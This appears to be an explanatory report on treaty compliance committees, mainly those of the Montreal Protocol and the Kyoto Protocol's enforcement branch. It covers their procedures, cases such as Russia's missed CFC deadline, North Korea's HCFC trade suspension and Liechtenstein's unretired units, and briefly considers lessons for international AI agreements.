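# Facilitative compliance committees in environmental treaties and their suitability for AI agreements

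## What is a treaty compliance committee, and why did environmental treaties create them?

A treaty compliance committee is a small standing body that examines whether a treaty's members are meeting their obligations and tries to bring them back into compliance when they are not. Most such committees belong to environmental treaties. The first was formed in 1990 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Others now serve treaties on climate change, hazardous waste, shared rivers and public access to environmental information. A typical committee asks a government to explain what went wrong and recommends a solution, often with technical or financial help. It cannot impose fines or issue binding orders. Only a few committees can start a process that leads to a state losing some of the benefits of membership.

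Anyone who wants to borrow this model for an AI agreement needs to know what problems its designers were trying to solve, because an AI agreement may face different ones.

### The basic terms

A *Party* is a state bound by a treaty, or a body such as the European Union, which can join some treaties in its own right. The treaty's *governing body* is the regular meeting of all Parties, usually called the Conference of the Parties or Meeting of the Parties. In most treaties, it makes the final decision on a breach (Fitzmaurice 2024, *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*). The *secretariat* is the permanent staff that collects the Parties' reports and prepares the meetings.

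The *compliance committee* has different names under different treaties. The Montreal Protocol calls it the Implementation Committee, and the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, calls it the Committee Administering the Mechanism for Promoting Implementation and Compliance. The *non-compliance procedure* is the set of rules under which such a committee receives, examines and closes cases. Sometimes the treaty itself creates the procedure, but more often the treaty's governing body creates it later, under a clause that allows it to.

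A *trigger* is the event or submission that starts a case. The Basel Convention's *Overview and Mandate* lists the three most common triggers: one Party complains about another, the secretariat raises a problem, or a Party reports its own problem. The last, called a *self-referral*, has no real counterpart in court. Under the Montreal rules, a Party may refer itself when it finds that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", and it must explain why.

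### Why courts fit badly

Older ways of dealing with a broken treaty include negotiation, arbitration and litigation before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. Arbitration and litigation are suited to cases where one state has wronged another, for example by building a dam that dries out its neighbour's river. The victim complains, a tribunal decides who is right, and the loser repairs the damage. This process does not suit a case where a country goes on producing ozone-destroying gases for three years past its deadline, because that country harms everyone a little, itself included, and nobody can trace a case of skin cancer in Chile to its factories.

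The traditional responses to a treaty breach work poorly for environmental treaties. *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* (Handl, 1997) points out that international law traditionally treats a breach as a matter between the wrongdoer and the state it directly injures, so a state that cannot show damage of its own may have no right to complain. A state can normally respond to a serious breach by suspending its own duties under the treaty, but a government that responded to illegal ozone-destroying gas by releasing more would only damage the ozone layer further. *The Paris Agreement Compliance Mechanism* (Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley, 2021) explains that countermeasures in general presuppose duties that states exchange with one another, whereas environmental duties serve a common interest.

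In July 2025 the ICJ narrowed the gap over who may complain when it delivered an advisory opinion on climate change. According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, the Court found that states owe certain climate duties to the international community as a whole, and that an uninjured state may demand that a breach stop but cannot claim reparation for itself. Handl's worry about standing is therefore weaker than it was in 1997, at least for climate. The incentives to sue have changed less, because a government that sues on everyone's behalf pays the legal costs and bears the diplomatic quarrel alone, while other countries get most of the same benefits without suing.

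Timing is another difficulty with courts. Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, argue that a committee can step in before harm occurs, while a court can only help to remedy harm afterwards. This may overstate the difference, since courts can also order a state to stop. But for gases that stay in the atmosphere for decades, a late ruling is much less useful than early contact from a committee. Foster and Voigt also acknowledge that committees need more follow-up than courts and that their decisions are less tied to a timetable.

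Litigation would also be out of proportion to many of the breaches. Environmental treaties change often as the science changes, so small failures are common, and Handl thought it unrealistic to take each one through formal proceedings. Many governments fail because they lack the means to comply, such as a customs database, which a court judgment would not provide. In 1990 the Montreal secretariat reviewed 41 Parties' reports on their use of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986, the baseline for every later cut. UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme, which houses the secretariat) reported that only 18 had sent complete figures, while 15 had sent incomplete ones and eight had said they had no data. The secretariat suspected technical reasons, though it had not investigated each case. Missing data is a less serious breach than illegal production, but it seems unlikely that more than half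 of these governments were hiding something.

Scholars disagree about why states fail to comply with treaties. Some think states mostly lack the money, staff or knowledge. Others think governments break a treaty when they gain more from breaking it than from keeping it, in which case help without a penalty changes little. Fitzmaurice emphasizes incapacity, while Handl thought deliberate or negligent disregard might be just as common a cause.

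### The choice made in 1989

UNEP's *Note on procedures and institutional mechanism for determining non-compliance* (1989) reproduces a more adversarial proposal from the United States, under which one Party would file a written complaint against another, with evidence. If the accused Party disputed the complaint, the case would go to arbitration, the International Court of Justice or conciliation under the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Parties could then recommend assistance, or recommend that the offender cut its production below its treaty limit by a multiple of the amount it had overproduced. The note also summarises comments from Senegal and Spain, which wanted a close link to dispute settlement too, but also training, information exchange and technology transfer for developing countries.

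Legal experts from about thirty countries met in Geneva in July 1989 and agreed on a non-confrontational procedure. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1989), they concluded that a committee should seek amicable solutions and that only the governing body should make decisions on non-compliance, which should take the form of recommendations. Most delegates insisted that the committee have no judicial function, and some of them added that they would not let any supranational body review their data.

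Accounts of these committees tend to emphasize kindness to poor countries. The founders had that motive, but they also did not want outsiders to judge their own governments. Fitzmaurice likewise suggests that states may prefer committees to courts because they keep more control over the process and its result. Membership was also a concern. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most Parties to the later Paris Agreement on climate change expected sanctions to discourage countries from joining, which would leave more countries free to enjoy the benefits without sharing the costs.

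Handl recognized early that this flexibility carries a risk, since Parties who see that a breach leads to discussion may conclude that the obligation itself is negotiable. Handl still judged the flexibility worthwhile because, although it may weaken individual rules, it keeps the regime as a whole intact.

### A missed deadline, step by step

Sandria, an invented Party, must tell the secretariat by 30 September each year how much of a controlled chemical it has imported. This year it sends no report. The one official who compiled the figures has left, and the customs office keeps its records on paper. The time limits below come from the Montreal procedure as set out in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998). Other treaties have copied the procedure with changes.

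The procedure starts when the secretariat notices the gap while preparing its own report to the Parties. In November it writes to Sandria and asks for an explanation. Sandria has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. The matter may well end here with a phone call and late data, since the rules leave room for the secretariat and diplomats to settle things quietly. Sandria could also have started the procedure by referring itself. Or a suspicious neighbour could have complained in writing, with supporting information, and the secretariat would have had two weeks to send Sandria a copy.

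Sandria has not answered by February, so the secretariat includes the matter in its report and informs the committee. The committee meets twice a year and takes up the case in July. A delegate from Sandria attends and tells it about the official and the paper files. The committee only has to identify the facts and possible causes "as best it can". It can ask for more information, but it can inspect the customs office only if Sandria invites it. Sandria's delegate may not help draft the recommendation, and this would be true even if Sandria had a seat on the committee.

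The committee recommends that Sandria send the missing figures by March and submit a *compliance action plan* (a plan with dates for ending the breach, which the committee then reviews). It also recommends that the treaty's funding body look into paying for a database. When the governing body meets in November, the Parties have had the committee's report for at least six weeks, and they adopt the recommendations as their own decision. Sandria must then tell the governing body, through the secretariat, how it is carrying out the decision. The committee closes the case once the figures arrive. Otherwise the case returns, and the next decision may be stricter.

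That first decision comes almost fourteen months after the deadline. This pace is tolerable for a late form, but it would be poorly suited to a danger that develops in weeks.

Sandria's case is ordinary. According to the Basel Convention, its compliance committee received ten submissions about particular Parties between the ninth and tenth meetings of the convention's governing body. The secretariat made nine of them, and a Party made the other about itself.

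### Helping, judging and enforcing

A committee's work is *facilitative* when it aims to help a Party comply through dialogue, advice and assistance. It is *quasi-judicial* when members apply the treaty's text to the facts and decide whether the Party has met its obligation. The Party has some of the safeguards of a court, such as notice and a right to be heard, but the committee cannot issue binding rulings as a court can. *Enforcement* means imposing an unwelcome consequence for a breach, such as a *suspension of rights*, which is the temporary loss of specific treaty benefits.

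A single case can involve judging, helping and enforcing. The committee is judging when it concludes that Sandria's report is missing, even though that judgment is easy, and it is helping when it suggests a database. If the governing body later barred Sandria from trading in the chemical, that would be enforcement. The Geneva experts of 1989 wrote that their committee should perform no judicial or quasi-judicial functions. Handl's reply describes what happens more accurately, because a committee must conclude that something is wrong before it can recommend a remedy. Handl argued that the response to a breach can be as flexible as the Parties like, but that the assessment before it is quasi-judicial by nature and loses credibility if it is decided on political grounds.

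Treaties differ mainly in how openly they give their committees the role of judging compliance and in what consequences may follow. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, divided its committee into a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch, and Ibrahim and colleagues call the whole body quasi-judicial. The Paris Agreement's rules forbid its committee to act as an enforcement or dispute settlement mechanism, but allow it to issue "findings of fact" about plain omissions such as a missing report, from which readers can infer that a party has not met its obligations.

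### The legal status of a finding

A compliance committee's findings are not usually legally binding. Fitzmaurice calls the procedures quasi-legal and allows one possible exception, Kyoto's enforcement branch. UNEP's *Decision III/2*, from 1991, describes the Montreal Protocol's committee as "an advisory and conciliatory body" whose recommendations must always go to the governing body for final decision. UNEP's *Decision IV/5*, from 1992, leaves the interpretation of the treaty ultimately to the Parties. The Paris Agreement's committee adopts its own decisions and reports on them each year, but they are not binding judgments.

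A committee's finding does not stop a court from considering the same question. The committee procedure is separate from formal dispute settlement, and a matter that a committee has closed is not *res judicata*, meaning finally settled by a court. If a committee and a tribunal were both about to decide whether the same Party was in breach, Handl, following the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, would let the tribunal go first.

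The governing body's endorsement can add legal weight. According to a summary by the law firm Beccar Varela (2026), the ICJ accepted in its 2025 opinion that a governing body's decisions may create binding obligations, and that they may count as an agreement among the Parties on what the treaty means, insofar as they express real agreement on that point. A decision that adopts a committee's reading of a disputed clause might qualify as such an agreement, but one asking Sandria for its import figures probably would not, because it doesn't interpret the treaty. Fitzmaurice suggests, however, that very harsh and binding penalties may need a treaty amendment to justify them, not just a vote of the governing body.

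Sandria's obligation to report also remains binding, however soft the committee's finding. The ICJ made this explicit for climate. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court said that a state in breach must stop, guarantee that it will not repeat the breach, and make full reparation to the states it has injured. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) adds that the Court rejected an argument by some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties take precedence in defining the consequences of a failure to comply.

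### Chronology

- 1990: Montreal Protocol, interim procedure
- 1992: Montreal Protocol, final procedure
- 1998: Montreal Protocol, revised procedure
- 2002: Aarhus Convention; Basel Convention
- 2005: Kyoto Protocol
- 2012: Water Convention
- 2015: Paris Agreement, Article 15
- 2018: Paris Agreement, committee rules
- 2019: Rotterdam Convention
- 2020: Paris Agreement, committee's first work plan
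- 2023: Stockholm Convention
- 2026: Basel Convention, committee's seventeenth meeting

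## How did the Montreal Protocol combine help with pressure?

The Montreal Protocol's compliance committee can only make recommendations. Its advice came to matter because other bodies connected to the treaty controlled money and trade, and by the mid-1990s some of these bodies had made their help depend on the committee's opinion.

### Reports and the list of measures

Every Party must report how much of each controlled substance it produces, imports and exports, first for a baseline period and then for every year. Most limits are percentages of the baseline, so a country without baseline figures has no usable limit. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that nearly every meeting in the committee's first five years opened with the secretariat's review of which Parties had reported.

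The committee consists of ten Parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) obliges it to exchange information with the treaty's aid fund, so a recommendation like the one for Sandria's database reaches people who can pay for it. In 1992 the governing body adopted a short menu of possible responses to a breach, which appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken*:

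- Item A: assistance, including help with collecting data, technology, money and training.
- Item B: cautions.
- Item C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, with or without a time limit. These include rights that concern trade, production, technology transfer and the financial mechanism.

Money and technology appear under both A and C, so the Parties can withdraw the same help they provide. But the list is only indicative, so the Parties don't have to try A before C, or use C at all. It took them 33 years to use C.

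The system's weak point is that governments report their own figures. Victor found that the secretariat checked whether incoming data looked reasonable, but neither it nor any Party had formally challenged a figure. The committee had never used its power to check figures. When Lebanon's population count differed from the UN's, which affected whether Lebanon qualified for aid, the committee advised that Lebanon's own number must stand.

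### Money and trade

In 1990 the Parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay for compliance in developing countries. It covers incremental costs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026), the extra expense of changes such as refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different gas. The Parties refill the Fund every three years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, in November 2026 they agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest from unspent funds.

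To qualify, a country must count as developing and consume less than a set amount of the chemicals per person. Qualifying countries, known as Article 5 Parties, also got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals. Nobody can apply the consumption test without data, so a government that reports nothing risks losing both benefits.

At first this risk was mostly theoretical. In 1994, after donors complained, the Parties decided to cut funding to any country that failed to report its baseline within a year of the Fund approving its national programme. Mauritania still sent nothing, and the committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status. Mauritania sent the figures within days, just before the governing body was due to vote.

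One case proves little, but Victor's numbers allow a rough comparison. The threat applied only to baseline data, and by 1995 every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline. Annual data, which carried no such threat, were chronically late, and about half of all Parties had still not reported for 1993. The comparison is imperfect because the Fund also paid consultants to compile the baselines, and Victor thought this money had done much more than the committee's own efforts. Still, the committee's questioning had some effect. On 16 occasions it summoned Parties to explain why they had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, while about half brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before.

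The protocol also used trade rules to put pressure on states outside the treaty. Parties had to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with these states, which Victor thought helped explain why so many joined. A state could escape the restrictions without joining by showing that it was meeting the limits anyway. The committee reviewed the data of 22 such states and accepted 13. This gave the committee some influence over states that had never agreed to the treaty, but the trade rules put no pressure on a Party that joined and then failed to comply.

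Donors were wary of having their own compliance reviewed. According to Victor, the United States became less supportive of a strong procedure from 1990 because it did not want a finding that it had underpaid the Fund. Contributions to the Fund were the one significant obligation that the committee had never discussed.

### Russia misses the 1996 deadline

Industrialized countries had to eliminate halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by 1994, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1996. The former Eastern bloc states counted as industrialized, although several could not afford the phase-out.

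Signs of trouble appeared as early as 1993, when the committee questioned Belarus, Russia and Ukraine about missing data. Russia then said it expected to miss the halon deadline, and asked for money, access to stockpiled halons or lenient treatment. The committee answered that it did not want to tailor the treaty to particular Parties and had no authority to do so.

In mid-1995 Russia appealed to the governing body on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, all of which expected to fall short of their obligations. The Parties sent the appeal to the committee, which treated it as its first formal set of submissions. Bulgaria and Poland had easier cases than Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, which needed expensive industrial projects and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because they did not count as developing countries.

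The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects, had no formal place in the ozone treaty. It offered countries funding on the condition that the committee approved their plans for returning to compliance. The committee would then review their progress regularly. Countries therefore had a financial reason to meet the committee's requests. Russia, a large producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ignored repeated requests even for estimates, but it supplied its full baseline data once the committee made them a condition of approving its plan.

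The committee was also lenient where that was useful. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the US$119 million in overdue contributions to the Multilateral Fund. The Parties quietly left this debt out of the settlement, and Victor suggests that raising it might have deterred the three countries from coming forward.

Exports were harder to settle. Russian chemicals were entering illegal trade, and neighbours such as Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, which had not yet joined the treaty, depended on Russian supplies. In December 1995, in Vienna, the governing body made international aid to Russia conditional on its reporting and progress, and restricted its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states. The other Parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection to the export restrictions. Russia kept producing CFCs for almost five years after the deadline, until its last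 CFC factories closed in December 2000 under a World Bank programme that donor governments helped to finance.

Russia stayed in the treaty, sent its data and eventually stopped production, though five years was a long delay for a chemical that was supposed to be gone. A court probably could not have ended production faster, because the government had no money for the conversion.

### CFC-11: the emissions that nobody reported

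Russia had announced its own breach. The procedure did much less well when nobody came forward.

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the last phase-out deadline, for developing countries, passed in 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and suspected unreported new production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate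 the rest, partly because few stations elsewhere were close enough to a possible source.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, partly because of its price. China responded with factory inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 atmospheric measurements showed that emissions had fallen back to near their earlier level, both globally and in eastern China.

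The compliance committee played little part in this because its work starts from national reports, and China's reports showed no problem. The Parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and they did not take away any of China's treaty rights. China probably acted because outsiders had published the location and quantity of the emissions, though its government also had its own reasons to act against illegal factories.

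The same gap exists today for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical plants. The atmosphere contains more of it than national reports can account for. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the Parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the terms for host countries.

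### How much did the committee achieve?

According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The committee was responsible for only a small part of this. Most Western industrialized countries cut CFCs and halons through their own laws, often faster than the treaty required, and didn't need the committee. Victor saw the committee directly influence countries only where compliance was fairly easy, such as when they had to send in a missing form.

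Affordable substitutes probably mattered more than any institution, and the violations that occurred where they were missing support this. In the 1990s American customs officers found newly made chemicals disguised as recycled ones, and Victor compared some of these substances to illegal drugs in value. The Chinese foam makers had a similar motive two decades later. In both places the treaty had made the old chemical scarce, some buyers still preferred it, and national police and inspectors had to deal with the violations.

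The committee's most distinctive contribution was as a gatekeeper for funding. Donors could not easily judge whether a Russian phase-out plan was serious. The committee gave them some assurance because its member governments knew the data and could call in the officials responsible. The plan would have been of little use without the GEF's money, and the GEF might have set similar conditions on its own.

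Help still accounts for much of the Protocol's success. In 2016 the Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all Parties have met their first targets, and the Fund has approved plans in 91 countries at a cost of US$174.5 million. Better alternatives have also reached the market, so help is again only part of the reason for the success.

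### The caseload in 2026

The committee last met in Bangkok on 18 and 19 July 2026. Reporting is much better than in Victor's time. Every Party had reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia still owed figures for 2024, according to the Implementation Committee (2026). The main cases of excess consumption are below. HFC figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Figures for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), older substitutes that still do some harm to the ozone layer, are in tonnes weighted by that harm.

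| Party | Substance and year | Reported | Limit | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | HFCs, 2024 | 108,546 | 38,791 | No reply to a letter and a reminder |
| Mali | HFCs, 2024 | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | Seeks a higher baseline; committee wants more evidence |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs, 2024 | 45,975 | 25,280 | New plan for 2027, after the Parties rejected one for 2035 |
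| Tajikistan | HFCs, 2023 | 457,613 | 424,270 | No compliance action plan yet |
| Israel | HCFCs, 2024 | 4.33 | 1.60 | Referred itself; back under its limit in 2025 |
| North Korea | HCFCs, 2024 | 51.43 | 50.70 | HCFC trade suspended |

Many apparent breaches turn out to be reporting mistakes. Zambia had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients, and its case ended when it corrected the figures. Other governments ask to revise their baselines, and these requests deserve some suspicion because a higher baseline means a higher limit. Mali asked for an increase of 273.5 per cent but supported the request only with signed declarations from importers. The committee asked for invoices, customs papers or survey reports, and gave Mali more time because conflict had disrupted its records.

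Two of the cases involved security. Israel explained that an emergency order had lifted import limits for defence and medical cooling systems during the war, and described its plans to replace the equipment. Somalia could not document its request for a higher baseline, partly because its intelligence agency keeps the records of some imported chemicals and gases. The committee offered to treat the records as confidential, but Somalia still doubted that it could obtain them.

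North Korea is the hardest case. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15* records that by 2014 the Multilateral Fund had approved US$22.9 million to help it comply. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023. Its plan called for zero production that year, but it reported 24.77 tonnes. The Parties cautioned it in 2020, 2023 and 2024. The Ozone Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations* shows that in 2025 the committee set a last deadline of 15 September for an explanation and a new plan. North Korea supplied neither.

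That November the Parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other Parties, the first time they had used item C to suspend a Party's rights. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* presents the ban as a way to "assist" North Korea in returning to compliance. North Korea is the only Party to have lost rights in this way, and the decision to suspend them was based on figures it had reported itself.

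The ban affects little trade. No Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, and only a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the ban wholly unacceptable and blamed its breach on UN Security Council sanctions, which had cut off the promised aid. UNEP confirmed that its projects there had stopped because of the sanctions, although it could still offer information and a place at regional meetings, neither of which North Korea had requested. In July 2026 the committee asked the secretariat to summarise the sanctions, which only the Security Council can lift, and to find out whether an online workshop would be feasible.

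## What did an enforcement branch add under the Kyoto Protocol?

The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee could suspend a party's rights without a vote of the governing body, and it could work from data that outside experts had already checked. It suspended rights in its first case, less than four months after receiving it. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol had a list of penalties for 33 years before they suspended anyone's rights. But most of the Kyoto branch's cases concerned faulty bookkeeping, and Canada, which was on course to miss its emission target by a wide margin, left the treaty before the branch could judge it.

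### How Kyoto counted emissions

Kyoto gave each industrialized Party an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for each *commitment period*. The first period ran from 2008 to 2012 and the second from 2013 to 2020. The allowance was divided into units of one tonne each. Parties could sell units they didn't need, and a Party that emitted more than its allowance could buy units or earn them by funding projects abroad that cut emissions.

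After each period, the Parties had some extra time to make final purchases of units. To meet its target, each Party then had to *retire* enough units to cover its emissions for that period, by moving them to an account from which nobody could use them again.

All this depended on national data, because a government that undercounted its emissions could sell units it really needed. A Party therefore could trade only if it had a working registry (an electronic account book for its units) and a *national system*, meaning the offices, staff and procedures that estimate its emissions.

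### Which branch took a case

Each branch had ten members. A bureau made up of the two branches' chairs and vice-chairs sorted the incoming cases. The enforcement branch received those about emission targets, the rules for estimating and reporting emissions, and the right to trade. These obligations applied only to industrialized Parties. The facilitative branch received the rest and could advise any Party. It was also supposed to warn a Party that seemed likely to miss its target, so it dealt with targets during the commitment period and the enforcement branch took over afterward.

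A case started with a *question of implementation*, Kyoto's term for a claim that a Party had not met an obligation. A Party could raise one about itself or another Party, but expert review teams raised the questions in all the enforcement cases described below. These teams were made up of specialists, nominated by governments, who checked the industrialized Parties' reports. A team first discussed a problem with the government and gave it a chance to correct the problem. The team listed the problem as a question of implementation only if it concerned a mandatory rule and the government had still not solved it.

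Reviewers could also recalculate a country's emissions. When they recalculated Slovakia's in 2012, the government objected, and the enforcement branch settled the dispute. It accepted the reviewers' figures for certain fluorinated gases and rejected their figures for road transport. The Montreal Protocol's committee, by contrast, never used its power in its early years to check figures.

In practice the branch relied on reviewers to flag problems. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) records the committee's concern that there were too few expert reviewers and that different teams might treat countries differently. (UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, whose secretariat also serves Kyoto.) Some reviews were also late. Canada's first took almost thirteen months, although the limit was a year.

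### From question to decision

The committee's rules, which the Parties adopted in 2005, set a deadline for every step. Cases about the right to trade followed a faster procedure.

| Step | Ordinary track | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Branch decides whether to take up the question | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Party may send a written defence | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Branch adopts a preliminary finding | 4 weeks after the defence or hearing | 6 weeks after notifying the Party, or sooner after a hearing |
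| Party may reply to the finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Branch adopts its final decision | 4 weeks after the reply | 2 weeks after the reply |

If each side uses all its time and nobody asks for a hearing, the ordinary track takes about 31 weeks and the fast track about 14. The invented country of Sandria waited much longer under the Montreal rules, partly because the governing body had to adopt the decision. Kyoto's governing body did not have to adopt the branch's decisions. It could hear an appeal, but only from a Party that had lost a case about its emission target and claimed the procedure was unfair. Overriding the branch took a three-quarters majority.

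### What a Party could lose

The consequences depended on the obligation:

- For a failure in estimating or reporting emissions, the branch declared the Party in breach and required a plan within three months.
- For a failure to meet the conditions for trading, it suspended the Party from emissions trading and from the project schemes until the problem was solved.
- For a missed emission target, it declared the breach, required a compliance action plan, barred the Party from selling units and deducted 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next commitment period. The Party could still buy units, since it would need them.

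The legal force of these consequences was never quite clear, because Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, and the Parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision. The governments that lost their trading rights still worked to regain them under the branch's procedure.

To illustrate the deduction, suppose that Sandria, an industrialized country, has an emissions allowance of 500 million tonnes for a five-year period. It emits 540 million tonnes and buys 10 million units from a neighbour, so it can retire 510 million units.

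- Excess: 540 − 510 = 30 million tonnes
- Deduction: 30 × 1.3 = 39 million tonnes
- Next allowance: 480 − 39 = 441 million tonnes, if the Parties had set it at 480 million

The additional 9 million tonnes work like interest. The 30 per cent penalty equals about 5.4 per cent a year over five years, so Sandria gains by overshooting only if it expects later cuts to be much cheaper. The United States had proposed a similar penalty for the ozone treaty in 1989.

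But Sandria loses nothing until the next period starts. If the Parties never agree on one, there is no allowance to reduce. If they do agree, Sandria helps set the targets and can hold out for 519 million tonnes instead of 480 million. The 39-million-tonne deduction then leaves it with the 480 million it would have had anyway. Sandria can also overshoot again. A second excess of 39 million tonnes becomes a deduction of 50.7 million from the period after that, and by continuing to overshoot, Sandria can keep postponing a growing debt.

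This problem arose early under the Kyoto Protocol. The Parties agreed on the second commitment period in December 2012, a few weeks before it began, and never agreed on a third. The Doha Amendment, which established the second period, entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

### The enforcement cases

The enforcement branch dealt with twelve cases, according to UNFCCC's list. Nine are below, and the other three concerned Monaco, Kazakhstan and, for a second time, Ukraine. Most of the dates for 2009 to 2012 come from UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

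| Party | Issue | Outcome | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system | Lost trading rights, April 2008 | 7 months |
| Canada | Registry | Branch dropped the case, June 2008 | 2 months after the case arrived |
| Croatia | Size of its allowance | Lost trading rights, November 2009 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | National system | Lost trading rights, June 2010 | 7 months |
| Romania | National system | Lost trading rights, August 2011 | 10½ months |
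| Ukraine (first case) | National system | Lost trading rights, October 2011 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | National system | Lost trading rights, December 2011 | 10 months |
| Slovakia | Parts of its national system | In breach, August 2012, but kept trading rights | Plan accepted after 2 months, case open until a further review |
| Liechtenstein | Emission target | In breach, February 2025 | 7½ months |

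Except for Canada, the times run from the final decision.

The enforcement branch's first case concerned Greece. Reviewers doubted that the country could keep producing reliable emissions estimates. Nobody accused it of emitting too much, and the first commitment period had only just begun. Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* lists the unsolved problems as the upkeep of the estimation system's institutional arrangements, the technical competence of its staff and its ability to deliver on time.

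The committee received the question on 31 December 2007, and the bureau referred it to the enforcement branch on 8 January. Greece sent a written defence and asked for a hearing, which took place on 4 and 5 March. The branch adopted its preliminary finding the next day. Greece objected in writing, but the branch confirmed the finding on 17 April, 100 days after the bureau referred the case. Greece could then no longer trade emissions. It submitted a plan in July, and the branch asked for a better one in October. Greece revised the plan, and the branch restored its rights on 13 November.

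Most of the later cases followed the same course, and the branch checked governments' claims of improvement before restoring their rights. In January 2012, Ukraine asked the branch to restore its rights before it had carried out its whole plan. The branch praised its progress but put off the decision, took expert advice and agreed a month later. After Lithuania's first request failed, reviewers examined its system again over two days in September 2012, and the branch restored its rights the following month.

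Croatia's case took much longer than the others because the government disputed the reviewers' calculation of its allowance, and training or new staff would not have resolved that. In November 2011 the branch found that Croatia's plan still did not meet the requirements of its decision. Croatia accepted the reviewers' numbers in December and could trade again in February 2012.

The suspensions may not explain all these repairs. They gave several countries a financial reason to act, because the collapse of heavy industry after 1990 had left those countries with large surpluses of units to sell. The branch recorded to the second when a country could trade again, which for Ukraine was 15:32:22 Greenwich Mean Time on 9 March 2012. But Slovakia kept its trading rights and still submitted its plan within five weeks, while Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, which had all lost theirs, took between eight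 weeks and three months. The comparison is rough because Slovakia's faults were smaller. Governments may also have acted because they disliked being in public breach of a treaty they meant to keep.

The enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading only because the treaty had created a market that governments wanted to use. An enforcement body under an AI agreement would have no benefits to withdraw unless the agreement gave its members something of similar value.

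### Liechtenstein's unretired units

Liechtenstein's case concerned the emission target itself. The country had until 9 September 2023 to retire units for the second commitment period. It held more than enough to cover its emissions of 1,558,777 tonnes but retired none, so all its emissions counted as excess under the treaty.

Liechtenstein told the reviewers that it had missed the deadline because of changes in its registry system. The bureau passed the case to the enforcement branch in May 2024. The government did not send a written defence or ask for a hearing, although its representative told the branch that it was ready to retire the units as soon as the system allowed. The branch adopted a preliminary finding on 31 October.

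Liechtenstein gave a fuller explanation in January 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025), it blamed changes of leadership, lost knowledge, trouble accessing the registry and poor communication, and promised more staff, training and written handover procedures. The branch confirmed the breach on 4 February 2025 and applied all the consequences for a missed target.

Two of these had no practical effect. The deduction would have been about 2.03 million tonnes under the formula, but there was no third period to deduct it from. The ban on selling units made no difference because the time for trading had passed, and the branch noted that Liechtenstein would be unable to sell even after regaining the right.

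The action plan was more useful. Liechtenstein submitted it in May, and the branch approved it in June. But the international transaction log, the central system that checked every movement of units, no longer allowed retirements for that period, so the branch invited the log's administrator to make an exception. UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) records that the retirement went through on 9 September 2025, exactly two years late, and the branch closed the case that month. The log shut down permanently on 31 March 2026, so a slower procedure might have left Liechtenstein with no way to repair its breach.

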